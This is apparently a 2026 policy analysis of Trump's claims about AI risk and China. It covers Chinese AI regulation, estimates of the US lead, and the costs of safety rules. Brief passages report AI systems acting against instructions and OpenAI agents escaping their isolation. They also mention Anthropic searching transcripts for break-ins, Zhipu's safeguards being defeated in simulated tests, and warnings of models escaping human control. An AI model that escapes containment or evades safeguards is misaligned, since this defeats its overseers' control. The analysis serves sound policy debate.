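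Trump's position is strongest on the misuse of closed models, because companies can see what their users do and cut them off. Open-weight models weaken that protection within months, so it works only if defenders use that time well. The evidence shows that when systems have acted against instructions, people have so far been able to limit the harm and repair the controls, but they have not reliably noticed in time. That is tolerable with today's models if tests have measured their behavior accurately.

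Nobody has shown that they can manage very fast progress. The best evidence about its speed is mostly secret, and the companies able to slow it are unwilling to do so alone. The government could at least find out more. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, which would take almost none of the company's research time. The claim that this risk "can be managed" is only a hope until someone in government can see the evidence and has the power to act on it.

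## Is China developing AI without guardrails?

China has regulated AI since 2022, and companies there must register many AI services with the government before the public can use them. No American federal law requires this. Trump was wrong if he meant that China has no AI rules, but closer to the truth if he meant that none of its rules hold back the country's leading developers.

China still has no single AI law, as the business news site Caixin pointed out on 4 November in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up comprehensive AI legislation"). Instead, government departments have written separate measures for different kinds of product. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet.

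### What companies must do

In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) traces the series back to March 2022, when measures took effect on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion must file a description and a self-assessment with the CAC within ten working days of launch. If it refuses to correct a breach, the CAC can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).

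Chatbots come under the interim measures on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must assess the security of any service that could sway public opinion and register it with the CAC through a provincial office. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot. The company must also obtain training data lawfully, moderate content and handle users' complaints.

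A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how the assessment works. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. It tests the model on a sample of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

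The 2023 measures set no fines of their own. Where no other law provides a penalty, regulators can warn the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the service. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Some labels must be visible to users, and others are hidden in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of the labels. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected it to apply to AI companions too. The CAC and other departments punish violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity.

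The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above all these measures and mentions AI for the first time. Its article on AI directs the state to support research, improve ethical standards and monitor risks more closely, but gives developers no specific duties. The rest of the law requires companies to protect their networks and stop illegal content from spreading. The CAC, the police and other authorities enforce it, and the amendments raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million).

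The measures on human-like AI, such as virtual friends and partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins describes them in detail. A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have submitted these assessments. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they must step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears suicidal. Regulators can close a service that refuses to comply and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if a breach endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The measures exempt work assistants, customer service bots and scientific research.

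Ten departments also introduced ethics reviews for AI in the spring of 2026. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) said the reviews turn abstract principles into procedures that others can check. An organisation whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up a committee to review it, and experts must also review some high-risk projects, such as those that affect people's emotions or health. The review requirement reaches further into research and development than the other rules, though the organisation's own committee does most of the reviewing.

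### Rules for AI agents

The Cyberspace Administration of China and two other regulators issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines name 19 uses for agents, in fields from scientific research to social governance, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The government wants 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). The same regulators are therefore responsible for both restraining agents and promoting their use.

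The guidelines sort decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mostly on companies to assess themselves. The guidelines set no penalties. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full translation of the guidelines, describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

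On 6 November, the day Trump recorded his interview, China's industry ministry added a more concrete check. Phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent must pass tests of how the agent works on the device before the ministry licenses them to connect to the network, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) ("Industry ministry: strengthen network access management for agent devices"). Manufacturers must report major changes to the ministry and retest the device. Upgrades sent over the internet also need an expert assessment first, according to Zhou Yuan's (周圆) Xinhua report (2026) on the same notice. A manufacturer cannot legally sell a phone in China without the licence, which probably worries it more than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

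China has dedicated rules for agents and human-like AI, as the Tsinghua academic Xiao Qian told Global Times. It has also promised, in a new national plan for digital development, to improve the registration of generative AI and extend registration to agents, human-like services and models that run on users' own devices. *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* ("Reasonably allocating cybersecurity duties in the use of agents"), published in Legal Daily on 4 December 2026, discusses the plan.

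### What the rules leave thin

Most of these rules protect consumers, personal data or the Communist Party's control of information. Catherine Thorbecke argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, September 2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. The rules fit that description. A company must show that its chatbot will not call for the overthrow of the government, but none of the measures described here requires it to show that its model cannot help someone build a biological weapon.

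They also do not limit training, apart from the rules on data. The 2023 measures exempt research and any service not open to the Chinese public, so a company can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. Recursive self-improvement would begin with such internal use. If AI sped up a Chinese company's research as it has Anthropic's, the measures would not require the company to tell the CAC.

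Open-weight models are another gap. The measures regulate services, so they hardly reach people who run a downloaded copy themselves, perhaps in another country.

Chinese officials know about these dangers. In September, China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and malicious use. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed it in an interview with the news site The Paper (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, "If AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?", 2026). But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

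One reason for the gap may be that many Chinese experts find stories of runaway agents unrealistic. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that people can always restrain an agent by limiting its computing power, money and permissions, or by switching it off. That argument was easier to defend in May, when the agent guidelines came out, than after OpenAI's agents got round their isolation in July.

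### Comparison with US federal law

China regulates ordinary AI products much more heavily than the US federal government does, but the two are about equally lax on the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

| Question | China | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies register AI services? | Yes, if the service could sway public opinion | No |
| Must they test models before release? | Yes, mostly for forbidden content | No, but some do so voluntarily |
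| Must they label AI-generated content? | Yes, visibly and in metadata | No general duty |
| Does the law restrict political content? | Yes, heavily | Hardly at all, because the Constitution protects speech |
| What protects users of AI companions? | Dedicated measures, with extra protection for minors | Mainly general consumer protection law |
| Must developers test for catastrophic misuse? | No specific binding test | No |
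| Must they show that they can control their models? | Guidelines only | No |
| Does the law limit training? | Rules on data, but no cap on computing power or capability | No cap on computing power or capability |

Some US states, including California, ask more of frontier developers.

The comparison weakens Trump's claim but does not fully answer his worry. Federal rules for American companies are no stricter than China's rules for their Chinese competitors. But if Congress required American developers to test for dangerous capabilities, they would face a requirement with no close equivalent in China. China could close that gap by requiring similar tests, and there were some signs in November that it might.

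### Beijing's promises in November

On 3 November, five days before CBS broadcast Trump's interview, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's innovation department, also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI and said the country would build safety into research as well as applications. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which current rules mostly don't cover.

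Wang wanted companies to disclose risks promptly and report accidents and security flaws to the authorities. But much of the speech was about making regulation less burdensome. Zhou Yifei (周逸斐, 2026) reports in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* ("How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs") that Wang promised transition periods, lower compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision with more room for mistakes. The agency would also review its rules regularly and change those that no longer fit.

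Wang gave no date for the law, and Beijing has made such promises before. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan. The 2026 plan again called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

More surprisingly, an essay published on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), appeared under the name Qingyuan. It also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that recursive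 self-improvement could cause. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, is less precise, and some readers take it to mean only a burst of intelligence.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reported Sheehan's reading in *Trump on superintelligence* but cautioned that some may see the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The essay also doesn't call for a slowdown.

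The rest of the essay supports that caution. The warning about human survival takes up one sentence, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author wants AI to remain under human control at all times and mentions red lines, but doesn't say what they are, and the essay imposes no requirements on Chinese companies. The author also asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment, criticises export controls, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

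The essay should still be taken seriously. Party journals don't usually print alarming claims about a strategic industry by accident, and Qiushi's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). In September, according to The Straits Times, China had dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". Trump was calling the same warnings a hoax that month.

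### What Chinese companies do voluntarily

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has gone further than Chinese law seems to require. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%.

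The filtering reduced the new model's possible gain of 57.5 percentage points by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot therefore accepted a worse result for the sake of safety, but still released a model far better at hacking than the one before.

Filtering suits open-weight models such as K3.1 Pro because it leaves some of the dangerous knowledge out of the model. A company can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. To undo Moonshot's filtering, they would have to find suitable material and train the model on it. A capable group of hackers could do this, but it would take more effort than removing the refusals.

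Zhipu, another Beijing company, has been less careful. It published the weights of GLM-5.3, so anybody can download the model, unlike Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. That was the highest score in the world on the test, above Mythos 5's, according to Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), though one score does not show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking overall.

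Zhipu had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate commitments on safety testing and security through an industry association. These promises are no easier to enforce than the accord Trump signed in September.

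Chinese developers do not seem reluctant to automate AI research either. In a post, jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they have less reason to restrain themselves voluntarily, since they do not expect the systems that would be hardest to control.

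### How far does Trump's claim hold?

The best argument for Trump's position is that no Chinese rule is known to have slowed the development of a frontier model. Chinese companies have to register their chatbots and censor their output, but they can train what they like. State media celebrate the release of powerful open-weight models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a Global Times article, presents Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, as part of the foundation for China's work on AI governance. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world, and anyone could download it.

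Beijing has also loosened proposed rules that might have hurt the industry. The first draft of the generative AI measures, published in April 2023, required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. It also gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version, published in July 2023, dropped the fines and the retraining deadline, called only for effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted research.

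When the government does intervene forcefully, it may be protecting the industry rather than the public. In April 2026 it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. This did nothing to make Manus's agents safer, but China Policy took it as a sign that Beijing now sees agents as strategically sensitive.

These examples show that Chinese regulators give way to industrial policy, but not that the rules are only for show. *China TMT*, a review of late 2025 by the law firm Bird & Bird, found that Chinese authorities had significantly stepped up enforcement on AI. Companies also risk more than the small fines in the AI measures, because the CAC can use other laws too. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking cybersecurity and data laws. In 2020, regulators stopped the payments company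 Ant Group from going public two days before its shares were due to start trading. Didi and Ant were two of China's most successful technology companies, and AI developers know that the government could act against them in the same way.

It is also hard to tell whether the rules have slowed anyone down. A Chinese executive who thought that registration had delayed the company by three months would have good reason not to tell a journalist. The rules may also hold companies back in ways that don't show up as a delay, for example if engineers spend their time on censorship instead of on making the model more capable.

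Trump's claim is therefore mostly right about limits on frontier development and wrong about nearly all other rules. Even the part he has right is a weaker argument against American guardrails than it seems. Chinese companies have built models good enough to worry him while registering their services, testing them before release and labelling their output, so those duties, at least, have not stopped China from competing. But tests for dangerous capabilities could take longer than asking 2,000 questions about forbidden content, and China's experience does not yet show how much they would burden developers.

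## How much could safety rules slow the United States before it fell behind?

A safety rule violates Trump's condition only if it delays the United States by much more than its lead over China. Estimates of that lead made since September 2026 range from about two to eighteen months. A four-month delay would put the United States behind China on the lowest estimate but leave it more than a year ahead on the highest.

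### How long is the lead?

The most recent estimate of the American lead is about three months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared open-weight models with publicly available closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts test results from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it found the first day on which a closed model had scored as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, is American, so the gap roughly measures the American lead.

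This figure rises by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so on this index a Chinese company matched Fable 5.1 within 52 days of its release.

The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability between open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. The gap in hacking skill is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October study for the group, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a similar gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

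Trump's own figure is much higher. In late September he said the United States was "about a year, maybe a year and a half" ahead, according to LaPresse's *AI, Trump dines with Anthropic CEO* (2026). He was arguing against a slowdown at the time, and said on 27 September, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'" (Constantin, *Let's go and let's win*, 2026). But a long lead is a poor argument against slowing down, because a country that is a year ahead can slow down for longer without falling behind than one that is three months ahead.

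Even David Sacks, who shares Trump's dislike of regulation, gave a lower estimate of the U.S. lead in June, six to nine months, according to BriefsFinance's *Trump's Former AI Czar Says The U.S. Is Only Months Ahead* (2026). The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
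|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Public models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several tests | About 8 months |
| Sacks, June 2026 | Not specified | 6–9 months |
| Trump, September 2026 | Not specified | 12–18 months |

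### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look better than it is. If Chinese companies do this more than American ones, public tests understate the American lead.

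Rankings also vary from one test to another. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. On Raschka's measure, the same model was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Willison quotes another index from Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, second to Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53). A headline about one result is therefore a bad guide to the lead, whichever country the result favors.

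Most of these estimates leave out companies' private models. Raschka warns that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. Chinese companies may have private models too, but METR found that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as before. American companies could well be further ahead than the public can see. The true lead might therefore be closer to Trump's figure, though nobody outside the companies can check.

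Trump may also have been thinking of chips. In January, PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated that claim half true, because the U.S. lead in models was only a few months but its lead in the quality and quantity of chips was commanding. The article also quotes Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan, who expected a Chinese company to match each new best American model in roughly six to 18 months. Trump's figure falls inside that range, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since taken less than two months to match Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index.

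China may not be behind the United States in using AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Chinese government estimate that over 60% of the country's large manufacturers would have adopted AI in some form by the end of 2025. A rule about frontier models would hardly affect competition in AI use, since factories mostly use smaller and more specialised systems.

For publicly available models, the evidence supports a U.S. lead over China of about three to eight months. Trump's estimate of a year is hard to justify unless he was including the U.S. advantage in chips or models that companies have not released.

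### Delays to release and delays to development

Some rules delay the release of a finished model, and others slow the research that leads to the next one. If every new model must wait two months for testing and the reviews can overlap, each model reaches customers two months late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. The company's engineers keep working in the meantime, perhaps with help from the model under review. But a rule that slows research by a fixed percentage causes a delay that grows for as long as the rule lasts.

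Raschka's measure would show the two-month wait as two months of lost lead, even if research had not slowed. Anyone using such an index to judge a testing law would have to allow for this.

**Safety plans and incident reports.** Publishing a safety plan barely delays AI development, because lawyers and safety staff can write it while training continues. If the paperwork took 0.5% of a developer's research effort, the delay over two years would be 0.12 months, or less than four days. Reporting an accident is also quick, but finding one may take longer. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts for break-ins must have taken some engineers away from other work, though a company that wants to know what its models are doing needs such searches anyway.

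Outside reviewers don't seem to slow a company much either. Anthropic released new models while METR's team was studying its research, and progress still ran at about double speed.

Trump has already weighed pre-release testing against the US lead in AI. In the spring of 2026 he postponed an executive order on AI, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order asking companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, according to a news report on the website of Senator Banks's office (2026). He apparently decided that a voluntary check would not threaten the lead.

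Republican congressman Brian Mast, quoted in the same report, argued that even a six-day lead matters because defenders can use a new model to find and fix security holes before China has one as good. On that view, a few weeks of testing would be a serious delay. But defenders get their head start only if the developer gives them the model before everyone else, which means delaying the general release.

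Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted organisations. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the researchers judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. The limited release shows how a company can use part of its lead for safety without stopping its research. It also shows that this time is limited, since Zhipu released its model to everyone with safeguards that simple techniques defeated in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

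A company that delays a release earns less money to spend on computing power, and its customers may go elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5, by Willison's figures, so some of them may not come back. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, a blog post, the software developer Bochinski (2026) complained that the administration had held back Anthropic's Fable while a Chinese model of similar quality was available to download, so the restrictions affected only American customers. This is one customer's opinion, and it ignores what defenders can do with the extra weeks, but it fairly describes what happens when the restriction stays after the lead is gone.

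Licensing would require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, and the delay would depend mostly on how fast officials work. Sacks warned in June that an "FDA for AI" could make the country lose its lead. The FDA, which licenses medicines in the United States, aims to review most new drugs in about ten months. If a similar agency took ten months to review each AI model, a three-month American lead would become a seven-month lag, and the best model on the market would be Chinese. Sacks is right about a licence that slow, but an agency that had to answer within 30 days would leave the United States ahead on any of the estimates above.

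Requiring a licence to train a model would slow a company more than requiring one to release it, because the company couldn't start the main training run until it had the licence. It could still use the wait to plan, prepare data and run small experiments.

**A pause in training** would reduce the US lead the most, by up to a month for every month it lasts. The actual loss may be somewhat smaller, because researchers could keep looking for better methods and companies could keep building data centres, so progress might be unusually fast when training resumed. This speed-up would be smaller if the pause also covered experiments or the use of AI to do research.

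Safeguards can also make a model less capable, as Moonshot's filtering of its training data did, but that loss is hard to convert into months of delay.

### A worked example

If Congress passed a demanding law that slowed American AI development by 5% for 24 months, American companies would make as much progress in that time as they would otherwise have made in 24 × 0.95 = 22.8 months. Their lead would shrink by 1.2 months. A complete halt of six months would shrink it by six months. The table shows how the law, a six-month halt and a one-year halt would each affect leads of 3, 6.5 and 12 months, which are Raschka's estimate, the middle of Barry's range and the bottom of Trump's.

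Trump hasn't said how far behind counts as "deep", so here it means six months or more. He might well set a higher threshold, since he described a lead of a year or more as "quite a bit ahead".

| Rule | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6.5 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% slower for 24 months (costs 1.2) | 1.8 months ahead | 5.3 months ahead | 10.8 months ahead |
| Six-month halt (costs 6) | 3 months behind: second | 0.5 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
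| Twelve-month halt (costs 12) | 9 months behind: deep second | 5.5 months behind: second | Level |

The 5% rule keeps the United States first on every estimate. The six-month halt puts it second only if its lead is as short as Raschka's figure, and even then not far behind. Only a year-long halt puts it far behind, and only if its lead is the shortest estimated.

To use up a lead of *L* months in two years, a rule would have to slow research by *L*/24, which is 12.5% for a lead of three months, 27% for 6.5 months and 50% for a year. To turn a three-month lead into a six-month deficit in the same time, it would have to slow research by 9/24, or 37.5%. Safety plans, accident reports and quick tests are very unlikely to slow research by anywhere near that much.

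All of this assumes that China's pace stays the same, which is doubtful. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so slowing American development might also slow China's, and the United States would then lose less of its lead than the table shows. But investors, researchers and customers might move to Chinese companies if American ones stopped work for half a year. That is a bigger worry with a halt than with a 5% slowdown, which few customers would notice.

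The example also assumes that every month brings the same amount of progress. If AI research has doubled in speed, a three-month gap now represents as much progress as a six-month gap did before. A small delay might also grow, because AI helps to build the next AI. A 5% cut in research today means slightly weaker research tools later, so the total delay over two years could exceed 1.2 months. People who expect recursive self-improvement soon therefore have reason to want a larger margin than the table suggests. They also have more reason to want safety rules, because faster progress leaves less time to test each model.

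### Security against theft and copying

Security rules slow research a little. Staff may have to work on isolated computers, ask for permission to use a model's weights, or wait for a second person to approve a transfer. But anyone who steals the weights of the best American model can use it immediately, without repeating the months of work behind it. Security may therefore be worth the trouble even to a company or government that cares only about preserving the lead and not about safety.

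Suppose better security slows research by 1% for two years, a delay of 0.24 months, and a successful theft would erase a 6.5-month lead. The security rule is worth the delay if it cuts the chance of such a theft over those two years by more than 0.24 ÷ 6.5, or about 4 percentage points. With a three-month lead, the threshold is 8 points. This calculation probably overstates how much of the lead a single theft would erase, because a stolen model does not come with the chips to run it widely or the researchers who know how to improve it. Even so, the threshold is low for a product that a foreign intelligence service would badly want.

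A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, through a method called distillation. It asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies were doing this with American models, according to IANS's *US ahead of China in AI* (2026). Asked whether China was stealing American intellectual property, Trump replied, "they're looking at us, and we're looking at them."

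Distillation may explain where Chinese models are weak. The Decoder suggested it as a reason Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. American companies train their public models to refuse such work, so there may be few good answers to copy. But the evidence is thin, because CAISI based its preliminary estimate of K3's hacking skill on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

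Companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. This would annoy some honest customers but would not slow research. Delaying a model's release might also help. Nobody can distil a model they cannot use, so a two-month testing period could delay Chinese imitators by up to two months. If they depend heavily on answers from American models, testing would shrink the American lead by less than the full length of the delay.

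### The November tightening of chip controls

Export controls try to preserve the lead by slowing China down instead of speeding America up. If American rules slow American research by a fraction *a* and export controls slow Chinese research by a fraction *c*, then over *T* months the lead changes by

(*c* − *a*) × *T*.

When the two fractions are equal, the lead stays the same. Chip controls that slow China by 5% would therefore offset the demanding safety law in the example above.

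The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, eight days after CBS broadcast Trump's interview, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The rule restricts chip exports to any data centre that sells "significant volumes" of computing power to firms from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that companies would also need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

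The U.S. rule tightening access to AI chips is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has finished consulting the public. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that day, and disputes over chips remained unresolved despite the warm tone, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

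American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was diverting Nvidia chips to China. The administration was also divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Trump has gone back and forth on the issue. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

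### Do the controls slow China or spur it?

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, and he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

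Critics reply that Chinese companies have learned from the shortage to manage without American chips. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had given Chinese chip makers the energy and government support to develop faster. His company wanted to sell to China, but the incentive he described is real, because a Chinese developer that can buy the best American chips has little reason to use worse ones from Huawei. The shortage also encourages methods that need less computing power, and a company such as Moonshot can release its model's weights so that other organisations' data centres can run it.

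Changes in the US lead don't show whether chip controls protect it. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The gap for these releases therefore halved while the controls were in force. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1, and nobody knows how large it would be if China had been able to buy all the chips it wanted.

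Both sides may be right over different periods. A shortage of chips slows a company immediately, while a new chip industry takes years to build. Export controls therefore make the most sense if the next two or three years will decide the race. If the race lasts for decades, China may end up making good chips of its own and no longer need American ones.

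## Does competition with China justify accepting AI risk?

Safety plans, accident reports and quick tests would cost the United States little of its lead, so it could adopt them and still stay ahead of China. Douthat's question, whether to accept the dangers of AI in order to stay ahead, is harder to answer for rules that would cost a lot of time, such as a long halt or a strict limit on automated AI research. The usual argument against such rules runs like this:

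1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. A Chinese win would be worse than the extra risk of disaster that comes with racing.
4. So the United States should accept the extra risk.

The argument is older than Trump's second term. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it spread among officials after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They came to believe that AI able to do nearly all mental work as well as people (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

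### What Trump and Sacks have asserted

Trump has asserted that being first brings a lasting advantage, with his slogan "whoever wins AI wins", but he has not argued that the country should run a serious risk to get there. When Douthat asked him whether it should, he said the danger was small and manageable. On that view, there is hardly any extra risk to weigh against a Chinese win. In practice he has sometimes prioritized the US lead, as when he postponed an AI order in the spring of 2026.

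David Sacks has argued the case more fully. In June he said that "every month counts" and that overreacting to AI could "hand this incredible technology to China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). He saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe and called AI "the new climate change", three months before Trump made the same comparison. But he also said that Anthropic's Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon and that he was open to evidence of a problem.

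Neither man is known to have argued that somebody will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. According to Fortune (2025), the advocates of rapid AI development whose views had come to prevail in Washington argued that if superintelligence is inevitable, the United States should build it before China does.

Trump and Sacks therefore mostly avoid the harder argument that the risk from AI is large but worth taking to stay ahead of China. If they became convinced that it was large, they would need a new reason to race.

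Sacks also defines victory modestly, as market share. "I would define winning as the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack," he said in 2025, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). By the tech stack he meant the chips, software and models that other countries buy. A country can lose market share and win it back. Although he also expects armies to depend on AI, a few points of market share would be a poor reason to risk a catastrophe.

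### How much risk would be worth it?

The claim that a Chinese win would be worse than the extra risk can be put in numbers. Let an American success be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a Chinese success 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how bad a Chinese win would be. If the chance of disaster is *r* and the United States has a chance *q* of being first, the expected value is

(1 − *r*) × (1 − *e*(1 − *q*)).

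Suppose that a cautious United States has a 60% chance of being first and a 5% risk of disaster, and that racing would raise its chance of being first to 90%. If *e* is 0.5, caution is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and racing is worth more if its risk of disaster is below 20%. If *e* is only 0.2, that threshold falls to about 11%.

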